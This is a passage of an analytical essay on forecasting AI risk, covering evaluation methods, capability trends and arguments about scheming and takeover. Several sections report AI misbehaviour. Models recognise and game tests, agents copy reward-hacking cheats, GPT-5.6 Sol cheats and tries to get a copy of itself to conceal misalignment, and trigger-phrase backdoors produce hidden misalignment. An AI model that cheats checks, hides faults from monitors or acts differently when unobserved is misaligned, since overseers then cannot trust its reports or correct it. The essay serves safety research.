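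To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have missed by far more than that. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores worked worse, with an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

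The researchers also tested whether instructions such as "you are a health assistant" could lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by five percentage points on average, but by 14 points when no instruction in the sample had made the power-seeking answer the more likely one. Companies most need a forecast in those cases, and the bell curve's error there was only slightly larger, at 18 points.

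All these forecasts assume that the test requests and the later ones come from the same distribution, and that the ten highest scores already lie in the part of the tail where the line is straight. Suppose one request in 100,000 concerns an obscure poison and always gets a harmful answer. A sample of 1,000 requests will almost certainly contain none of these, so they won't affect the ten highest scores. The fitted line will then give the riskiest of 100,000 requests a one in 60 chance of getting a harmful answer, although there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is certain to get one. Extreme value theory gives a better reason for choosing a curve than the O-ring data did, but it can't show that a sample has reached the straight part of the tail.

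### Replaying real conversations

A company can make its tests of a new model resemble real use by building them from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model then writes the next reply. Another model grades these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about having used a tool, and the frequency of each kind is the forecast for the new model in use. After the release, the same grader measures the actual frequency.

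The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Across 60 forecasts for three of these releases, predicted and actual frequencies correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their main predictions before seeing the outcomes. They also compared replayed conversations with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. Where a frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, they predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases using replayed conversations and in seven using challenging prompts. This difference is plausible because requests chosen for their difficulty are a poor sample of ordinary ones.

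However, a much simpler method did about as well. It assumes that each kind of misbehaviour will be as frequent as it was with the previous model, much like the rule that predicted this week's flu visits from last week's. For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations was more accurate than this method in 11 of 20 categories but no more accurate on average, though the researchers had predicted it would be. It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose frequency changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. A company can't know in advance which categories will change that much, but it would presumably want a forecast mainly to learn about changes.

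The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own period of use, so that the users' messages came from the right distribution. The largest errors remained, which meant they came mostly from differences between the software that replayed the conversations and the software that served real users. Without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

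Replaying an agent's work is harder. A single task may involve hundreds of tool calls, and rerunning them on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues let another model imitate the tools' responses. They then gave a judge, also a model, pairs of continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first, but 49.5% of the time once the imitating model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool calls. A judge that was guessing would pick it 50% of the time. This shows that the simulations looked realistic to that judge, but not that an agent would behave the same way with simulated tools as with real ones.

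Replayed conversations contain only what users have already asked. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear among a million replayed ones. If the company connects the model to bank accounts for the first time, no old conversation will contain a transfer. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence about such sudden changes in what a model can do.

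### Tests that look like tests

The company can treat test answers and later answers as exchangeable only if it thinks that it makes no difference which of them came from a test. That judgement is wrong if the model can detect tests and behaves differently in them. Few people take the grue hypothesis seriously, because a stone's colour doesn't depend on whether anyone looks at it. But a model's answer can depend on signs that someone is testing it, so "harmless in tests, harmful otherwise" is a much more reasonable hypothesis than "all emeralds are grue".

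Suppose a model never answers harmfully when it identifies a request as a test, but gives harmful answers to one in ten other requests. If it recognises 99% of tests, only about one test answer in 1,000 will be harmful, and there is a 37% chance that 1,000 test answers will all be harmless. The likelihood ratio in favour of a model that is always harmless is then only 2.7. If the model recognises only 5% of tests, the chance of 1,000 harmless answers is about 10^−43. The same test result is therefore far stronger evidence that a model is always harmless when the tests are hard to recognise.

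Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable OpenAI's tests were. They gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work in separate sessions and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The researchers also looked for metagaming, their term for reasoning about how someone will check or grade the work. They found it in 62% of runs on tests for scheming (secretly pursuing a goal against the developer's wishes) and 76% of runs on tests for cheating, but in only 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones.

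Models may also be less aware of testing than the 99% suggests. GPT-5.2 made those classifications when asked to, and its reasons were mostly obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. It may not have considered the matter while doing the tasks. When asked, it recognised the tests for cheating every time, but only 1.2% of runs included a statement in its written reasoning that it was being tested for alignment. The figure for the scheming tests was higher, at 27%, and the 76% for metagaming came from the same cheating tests as the 1.2%. How aware the model seems depends a great deal on which of these measures is used.

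A model may also respond to signs of a test without writing anything about them. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, its system card for the model released in November 2026, describes more signs that the model knew when it was being tested. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model took fewer improper actions than its predecessor in simulated workplace tasks. This could mean that it behaves better at work, or that it more often recognises a simulated workplace. Test scores alone can't show which explanation is right, so realistic tests and comparisons with real use are more useful than more of the usual tests.

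### Agents that see other agents cheat

Even a realistic test can mislead if the model is tested alone and later works in a team. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests for the code was faulty, so no correct program could pass them all. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code to satisfy particular tests, and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by having its program return the wrong answer that the test required. Most of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

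Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted. The record marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in this record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The teammate's cheat explains only part of the difference between 7% and 94%. The instructions for teams also said that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When agents working alone were given the same statement, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen anyone else do so. Vaid later varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. A single cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96%, which is a better measure of the effect of seeing a cheat.

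Other models reacted differently. With one accepted cheat in the record, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, compared with 9% without it. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 58% and 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so even the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

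Rejecting the cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. This suggests that agents learned how to cheat from the record, as well as treating acceptance as permission. A warning from an honest agent in the team's chat worked much better, provided that the cheat was not marked as accepted in the record. With the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unmarked and 82% when it was marked as accepted.

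Vaid also placed a cheating agent in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The spread of cheating depended heavily on the problem, even with the same model and the same kind of network. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds when honest agents posted no warnings. On the other, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the results are a poor basis for expecting 94% of agents to copy misconduct in other kinds of work.

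Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* offers some evidence from outside such experiments. It describes undesired behaviour that seems to have spread among a group of agents through a message board. But agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were looking for ways to cheat, so those that read it may already have been more inclined to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because Vaid decided which agents saw a cheat.

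### Training with unexpected effects

Predictions also go wrong when people misjudge what a model has learned. A well-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through obstacles to reach a coin. In an experiment published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. In training, "get the coin" and "go to the end" had led to the same actions and the same rewards, so however often the agent succeeded on such levels, the researchers could not have known which of the two it had learned. Training on some levels with the coin in other places greatly reduced the problem.

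In CoinRun, the alternative rule is easy to see afterwards. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found a stranger effect, which they named emergent misalignment. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a small set of questions chosen to reveal the effect, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

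In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, and training on the same code did not have this effect. The original training had apparently taught the model something closer to the character of an assistant that would secretly give a user bad code, rather than just the writing of bad code. In another version, the code in the training examples was insecure only when the request contained a certain trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present but hardly any otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have seen almost nothing wrong.

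Later work by Betley and colleagues shows that the training data need not look harmful. A model they trained to use outdated names for birds behaved in other conversations as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and named the telegraph as an important recent invention. They trained another model to pursue the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second Terminator film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in that film, although no training example had shown it doing so. This model's behaviour changed with the date, as in Goodman's puzzle, and a tester could have predicted the change only by thinking of the films.

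Training can also have much narrower effects than its designers hope. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested whether stories about well-behaved AI systems make a model better behaved. The researchers trained three versions of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. The first was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose the right action, the second on the same number about systems that choose the wrong one, and the third on neither set. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

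On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the version that had read about good behaviour ranked first and the one that had read about bad behaviour ranked last, as expected. On five of seven sets of more varied chat tests, these two versions scored about the same, and each did better on one of the other two sets. On tests in which the model worked as an agent, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

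The result comes from one model and one collection of documents, and a larger or different collection might work better. Still, it is hard to find a rule that would have predicted both this result and Betley's. In Betley's, several thousand examples of flawed code affected answers about unrelated subjects, while here hundreds of thousands of documents about AI behaviour had little effect on how an AI agent behaved. For now, developers who want to know how far the effects of training reach have to test the model on cases very different from the training data.

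### Average scores and single tasks

Many people compare models by their average scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It also tests models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of these standards on average. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reported that their index scores were also close, at 164 and 166.

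The agreement did not hold a month later, when Hong (2026) tested the models' successors in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The successors were again roughly tied on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% on Epoch's tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models Epoch tested met its standard for employees on any task.

An overall score can hide differences like these because it averages over different abilities. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 in mathematics, by enough to set a record, but behind it in software engineering. Two models with such profiles can tie on the index but differ on a particular mixture of work, and their order can reverse from one mixture to another. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in fields such as finance,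 law and chip design, but called it bad at software engineering. Epoch's tasks come from a single organisation and exclude at least one task that models can already do, producing basic charts. The distribution of real work differs between companies, so a company should test models on a sample of its own work.

An average success rate is also a poor guide to whether a system will succeed at the next task, even when the distribution stays the same. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six imaginary systems for driving cars, each of which succeeds on 62.5% of trips. One fails mainly on winding roads and another mainly in fog, so passengers can use these two safely by checking the route or the weather before they leave. The failures of two others follow no simple pattern by route or weather, so passengers never know which trips to avoid. The paper argues that people should prefer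 a more predictable system when everything else is equal, and should train separate programs to predict from each task's features whether a system will succeed.

In 2025 Lexin Zhou and colleagues rated about 16,000 benchmark questions by how much they demanded of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, and used the ratings to predict with about 88% accuracy whether models such as GPT-4o would answer a question correctly. This approach is more promising for new kinds of task than an average score is, because an unfamiliar task may combine familiar demands. A bank transfer, for example, requires a system to read an amount correctly, follow a rule about limits and notice a suspicious account number, and the company can test each of these before it connects any accounts. It would still have to test whether the system can do all three together while a fraudster is trying to mislead it.

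## From present AI systems to more capable ones

Nobody can test the next version of an AI system before it is built, so people have to infer its abilities and behavior from earlier models. Its abilities are easier to forecast than its behavior, because researchers have measured the abilities of AI models for years and can extend the trend.

### Extending a trend in capabilities

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes running each model on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then fits a logistic curve to the model's results, as Dalal and colleagues did with the O-ring data, but with human working time in place of temperature. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length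 at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

A model with a two-hour horizon may always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others, rather than having an even chance at each. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

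METR (2026) calculated that the longest horizon of any model doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, a growth factor of 3.6 a year. METR uses an exponential curve for this trend because a straight line and a hyperbola (which reaches infinity at a fixed date) fitted the data up to March 2025 much worse. A logistic curve starts out like an exponential one and then levels off. METR had seen no sign of levelling off, and notes that small changes in the data would greatly change a ceiling estimated from the early part of the curve. This instability is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that there is none. Similarly, the flights above 53°F left open what would happen in colder launches.

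In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, used the trend to forecast the rest of the year. The best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and the usual rate of doubling would have brought the record to a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because progress seemed to have sped up, and gave 40 hours as the 80th percentile. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. METR had by then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That estimate was weak evidence on its own, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but the model had also solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time.

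METR was running out of hard tasks. In May it added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got no usable figure, because the model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such runs:

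| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That judgement is sensible, but it relies partly on the trend, so the model can't also be used to test the trend.

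The speed of the trend seems to be better established than its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is because multiplying all horizons by the same number shifts the trend line on a log scale without changing its slope. At a doubling time of 196 days, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date of any forecast milestone by about eight months. An error that affects newer models more is worse because it changes the slope. METR corrected an error of this kind in March 2026, lowering the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less.

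It is also unclear what a steady doubling means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Gregory Lewis argues more generally in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that no measure of AI capability has equal units like the degrees on a thermometer. Whether progress looks steady, explosive or slow depends partly on the scale used.

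The scale may also mean something different for very long tasks. Cotra points out that a test with a hundred short questions is a hundred short tasks, and suspects that many months-long projects are also bundles of shorter tasks. If so, a model that reliably handled two weeks of work might, with good record-keeping, make progress on projects of almost any length. The horizon would then jump without a similar increase in the underlying ability. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing up a large project is itself a long task.

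### From benchmarks to real work

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons based on benchmarks with horizons from real work at Google and OpenAI, using OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) for the latter company. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that the gap has been growing.

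This is strong evidence that a benchmark horizon is not the length of job one can hand over to a model. It is weaker evidence about the models' abilities, because some real tasks may be impossible, an objection Naam also considers. If more than a fifth of the tasks in a company's records fail because a file is missing or the idea was wrong, even a perfect model would have no 80% horizon.

Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but warned that they mostly cover programming and mathematics. Developers have concentrated on these fields, where training is easier because a computer can check the answers automatically. Progress in other abilities may not have accelerated.

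The boldest extrapolation concerns AI research itself. METR investigated Anthropic and reported that its models' scores on an internal capability index rose about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. METR attributes most of the continuing acceleration to AI, but Anthropic had it redact the reasons. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this would imply:

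1. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and through more computing power. If both had contributed equally and only algorithms sped up, algorithmic progress would have to triple to double the total. Cotra allows for a factor of two to three.
2. Algorithmic progress in turn needs researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour speeds up, the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in progress, so between four and nine.
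3. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings the required speed-up to roughly ten.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about a factor of twelve, which is consistent with this. Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. But the extrapolation starts from one ratio between two years at one company. A curve with an adjustable growth rate can match a single ratio exactly, so no data are left to check whether the curve is right. In the same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

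### A base rate that failed

People who distrust such curves often prefer to ask how frequently something has happened before. That approach would have failed badly in mathematics in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, using the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to djbinder, nothing like this had happened before in the history of science.

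A base rate can fail badly here, as an invented example shows. Suppose that mathematicians had solved at most four problems of this kind in each of the past 30 years. If we judged those years exchangeable with the next one, we would give a new record a chance of at most 1 in 31, which is low but not shocking. But if solutions arrive independently at a pace of four a year, the chance of two dozen or more in six months is about 4 in 10^18, so luck could not explain such a jump. Any real frequency from earlier decades comes from people who worked without much help from AI, and by 2026 that had changed.

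A forecaster who had chosen recent AI progress as the reference class would have done better. By the middle of 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That result gave reason to doubt that the old rate would last, but it was not enough to predict solutions to dozens of open problems.

Like the record in mathematics, a record of good conduct in weaker models could be a poor guide to more capable ones if the more capable models behave well or badly for different reasons.

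### One critical step or many small ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that good conduct in present models is little comfort. Their argument has roughly these premises:

1. Developers don't write a model's goals. They train the model until it behaves well, and many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training.
2. Developers can safely learn from mistakes only while a model is too weak to take over from people.
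3. A model that could take over would be in a situation that differs in kind from every earlier test, because it would have an option that no tested model had.
4. Goals that lead to the same conduct without this option can lead to very different conduct with it.
5. After a takeover, nobody could correct the model.

The first four premises imply that we can't learn from tests of weaker models which goals a stronger model will act on. With the fifth, they imply that the developers' methods have to work on the first critical try. The CoinRun agent illustrates premises 1 and 4, since the coin was always at the end of the level until researchers moved it. The argument shows that the tests can't rule out a takeover, but not that one is likely. To show that, Yudkowsky and Soares need a further argument that most goals a model might acquire would be bad for people.

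Critics of the book, including Clara Collier in the magazine *Asterisk*, reply that the argument depends on a sudden leap in capability. If developers instead build each model only slightly more capable than the last, they can test it, fix the problems they find, and use it to help examine its successor, without having to extrapolate far beyond the evidence at any step.

How safe it is to move to more capable systems in small steps depends on the tests at each step. Suppose there are 20 steps, each with a 1% chance that a dangerous change goes unnoticed. If the steps are independent, the chance of missing at least one such change is about 18%. If better tests reduce the chance at each step to 0.1%, the total falls to about 2%. But taking smaller steps won't help if every test has the same blind spot.

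Small steps work best when there are warning signs before a disaster. If NASA had lowered the launch temperature by one degree at a time, engineers would probably have seen many more damaged rings before they lost a shuttle, because the second ring usually held when the first one failed. The dispute is about whether a takeover would give similar warnings, which makes premise 3 the central one. Both sides can agree that ability grows gradually. But a model that understood its position and had goals of its own might behave well as long as a takeover attempt would fail, then abruptly stop when it expected to succeed.

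A good answer to this is that the chance of success would also rise gradually, and models may differ in how long they are willing to wait. A model that expects its developers to replace it with a successor that has other goals has a reason to act early, even at poor odds. People might therefore see clumsy attempts before competent ones. This pattern seems plausible to me only if many models have bad goals, since one patient model would be enough to break it.

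Researchers disagree about how well present models behave. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in 2025 that most are fairly well aligned, meaning that their goals are largely what their developers intended. He remained worried because the hard cases have yet to come, such as judging work that people can't check and training models to pursue goals over long periods. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was harsher in 2026, writing that models oversell their work, pass over problems and say they have finished when they haven't. If Greenblatt is right, premise 1 already causes trouble in ordinary use. Our sample is still limited to models that people can supervise, even if Hubinger is right about how they behave.

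Fewer visible faults in a future model could mean either that it behaves better or that it hides its faults better. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported such incidents, because worse tendencies would probably have come to light too. METR added that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. To distinguish improvement from concealment, we need to know how the faults disappeared. METR therefore counts it in OpenAI's favour that the company does not train its models against their written reasoning, since doing so would encourage models to disguise it.

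In its 2025 essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the company Mechanize complained that nobody can test the pessimistic case. The complaint is partly fair, because good behavior by weak models doesn't support the theory that weak models behave well and strong ones don't. But it doesn't support the theory that good behavior will continue either, as long as both theories predict it equally well. Researchers can also test some of the premises separately, as they did with premise 1 in CoinRun.

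### Counting the goals a model might have

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses an argument that would fill the gap in the pessimistic case. The argument is that a model needs fairly specific goals to get high reward in training without scheming, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well now helps it gain power later. "More" schemers than non-schemers would therefore do well in training, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith puts more trust in a weaker, "hazy" version, that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight unless we know why training would avoid it. He estimated about a 25% chance of scheming when developers use ordinary methods to train models to pursue goals and the models are capable of scheming.

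Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope answered with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). A network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new cases, but far more functions fit the training examples and do anything elsewhere. By this reasoning, we should expect networks to fail on new cases. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible additions of two four-digit numbers. Almost every function that fits those 992 gets nearly all the others wrong, but the network learned to add numbers it had not seen.

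Training could in principle reach networks that fit the training examples but fail on new cases. Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced some by rewarding networks for getting new cases wrong. These networks were almost perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on others, although their parameters were often close to those of networks that generalize well. Ordinary training avoids them because of its inductive bias. Counting the functions a network can represent does not capture this bias.

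The parody about overfitting shows that the count alone is not sufficient. It is weaker evidence that training avoids schemers. We know that networks generalise because researchers tested them on new examples, which a network that had only fitted its training data would have failed. A schemer would pass the same test, so the results that refute the overfitting argument have a likelihood ratio close to 1 for scheming.

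Hubinger objected that Belrose and Pope should count the programs that produce each behaviour, not the behaviours themselves. Simple functions then get a large share, as they do in Solomonoff's mixture, and the count no longer predicts overfitting. Whether schemers also get a large share depends on how simple they are for a network. Belrose and Pope think they are not simple, because networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input does, and a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. But Betley's models did learn to change their behaviour sharply in response to a trigger phrase or a date, so this tendency is not strong enough to settle the question.

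Belrose and Pope also doubt that a model has a goal in the sense the argument requires. They imagine a hospital program that uses a language model to generate many treatment plans and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to end in a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it would pick one that fools the second program, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than plot against lawyers. On their view, a "goal" is our summary of how a system behaves, and a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet has the right goals in every sense that matters.

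That conclusion assumes, contrary to premise 3, that the situations a future model meets will be like those in which people observed it. The hospital program is also a poor analogy for newer systems. In one incident that OpenAI reported to METR, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. This shows that the model made plans about the people checking on it, but not that it had a long-term goal.

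Carlsmith replied to Belrose and Pope that the counting argument is not the only one in his report. Others are based on the path that training takes. For instance, a model might pick up a goal early on, come to understand that it is in training, and then behave well to protect that goal. Objections to the principle of indifference don't affect this argument, but it needs its own evidence.

As Bertrand's random chord shows, the result of the count depends on what we treat as equally likely. We could spread probability evenly over goals as people describe them, weight programs by their length, or spread probability evenly over all settings of a network's parameters, and each choice may give schemers a different share. A defender can answer that friendly goals get a tiny share under nearly all of these choices, unless we deliberately build them in. But "nearly all" is itself a count, and its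 result depends on how we weight the choices.

Of all possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse, very few would give it legs, yet most animals that clever have legs because natural selection favoured them. Similarly, friendly goals could be very rare among possible goals and still be the usual result of training, though they could also be rare among the results of training. Counting possible goals gives a fair reason not to assume friendliness without evidence, but what training selects for matters far more.

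### Putting a number on catastrophe

People who disagree about these arguments often state probabilities that AI will cause human extinction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), argue that governments should not rely on these numbers. They consider three grounds for a forecast. Insurers use the frequency of past accidents, but there is no reference class for extinction by AI. Astronomers calculate an asteroid's path from a theory, but there is no comparable theory of AI. The third ground is forecasters' judgement, and nobody has a track record on events of this kind.

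A good forecasting record on ordinary questions doesn't fill the gap, because errors about rare events barely change the score. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.01% and a forecaster says 1%, which is a hundred times too high. By the earlier formula, this error adds only about 0.0001 to the forecaster's average Brier score. We would need about 300 independent forecasts like this, with none of the events happening, to seriously doubt the 1% figure.

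In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. Months of discussion barely brought the groups' estimates closer together.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such figures don't deserve the trust we give an insurer's estimates, but that doesn't mean governments can do without any estimate. Governments act as if a risk is too small to justify action when they do nothing about it, and as if the risk is large when they ban a technology. Stating a range and the reasons for it at least lets other people find the weak step in the reasoning. The case against the numbers is strongest when someone multiplies a guess of 3% by billions of lives and treats the product as a measurement.

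The estimates may also fail to converge over time. Each year without a catastrophe fits both the hopeful theory that developers can keep models under control and the fearful theory that models are still too weak to take over. If both theories made a safe year certain, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and no number of safe years would change anyone's estimate.

But the theories make different predictions about some of what might happen in a safe year. Suppose that, if the fearful theory is true, there is a 20% chance each year that monitors catch a model preparing to seize power without having been told to, because some models will try too early. If the hopeful theory is true, suppose the chance is 2%. One such discovery would multiply the odds of the fearful theory by ten. A year of careful monitoring without one would multiply the odds of the hopeful theory by only 98/80, or about 1.2. Ten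 independent years without one would multiply them by about 7.6, enough to lower someone's credence in the fearful theory from 50% to 12%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation fails once models can hide from the monitors, but it shows that years without a discovery can be evidence for the hopeful theory if people are monitoring the models.

Researchers can also search for hidden goals directly. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it; three succeeded. If a method finds three quarters of hidden goals and raises no false alarms, it is four times as likely to find nothing in a model without a hidden goal as in a model with one. Four teams are too few to establish that rate, and a goal that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that arose by itself. Even so, unlike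 a year of safe operation, such a search can provide evidence about a model's goals before the model is able to act on them.
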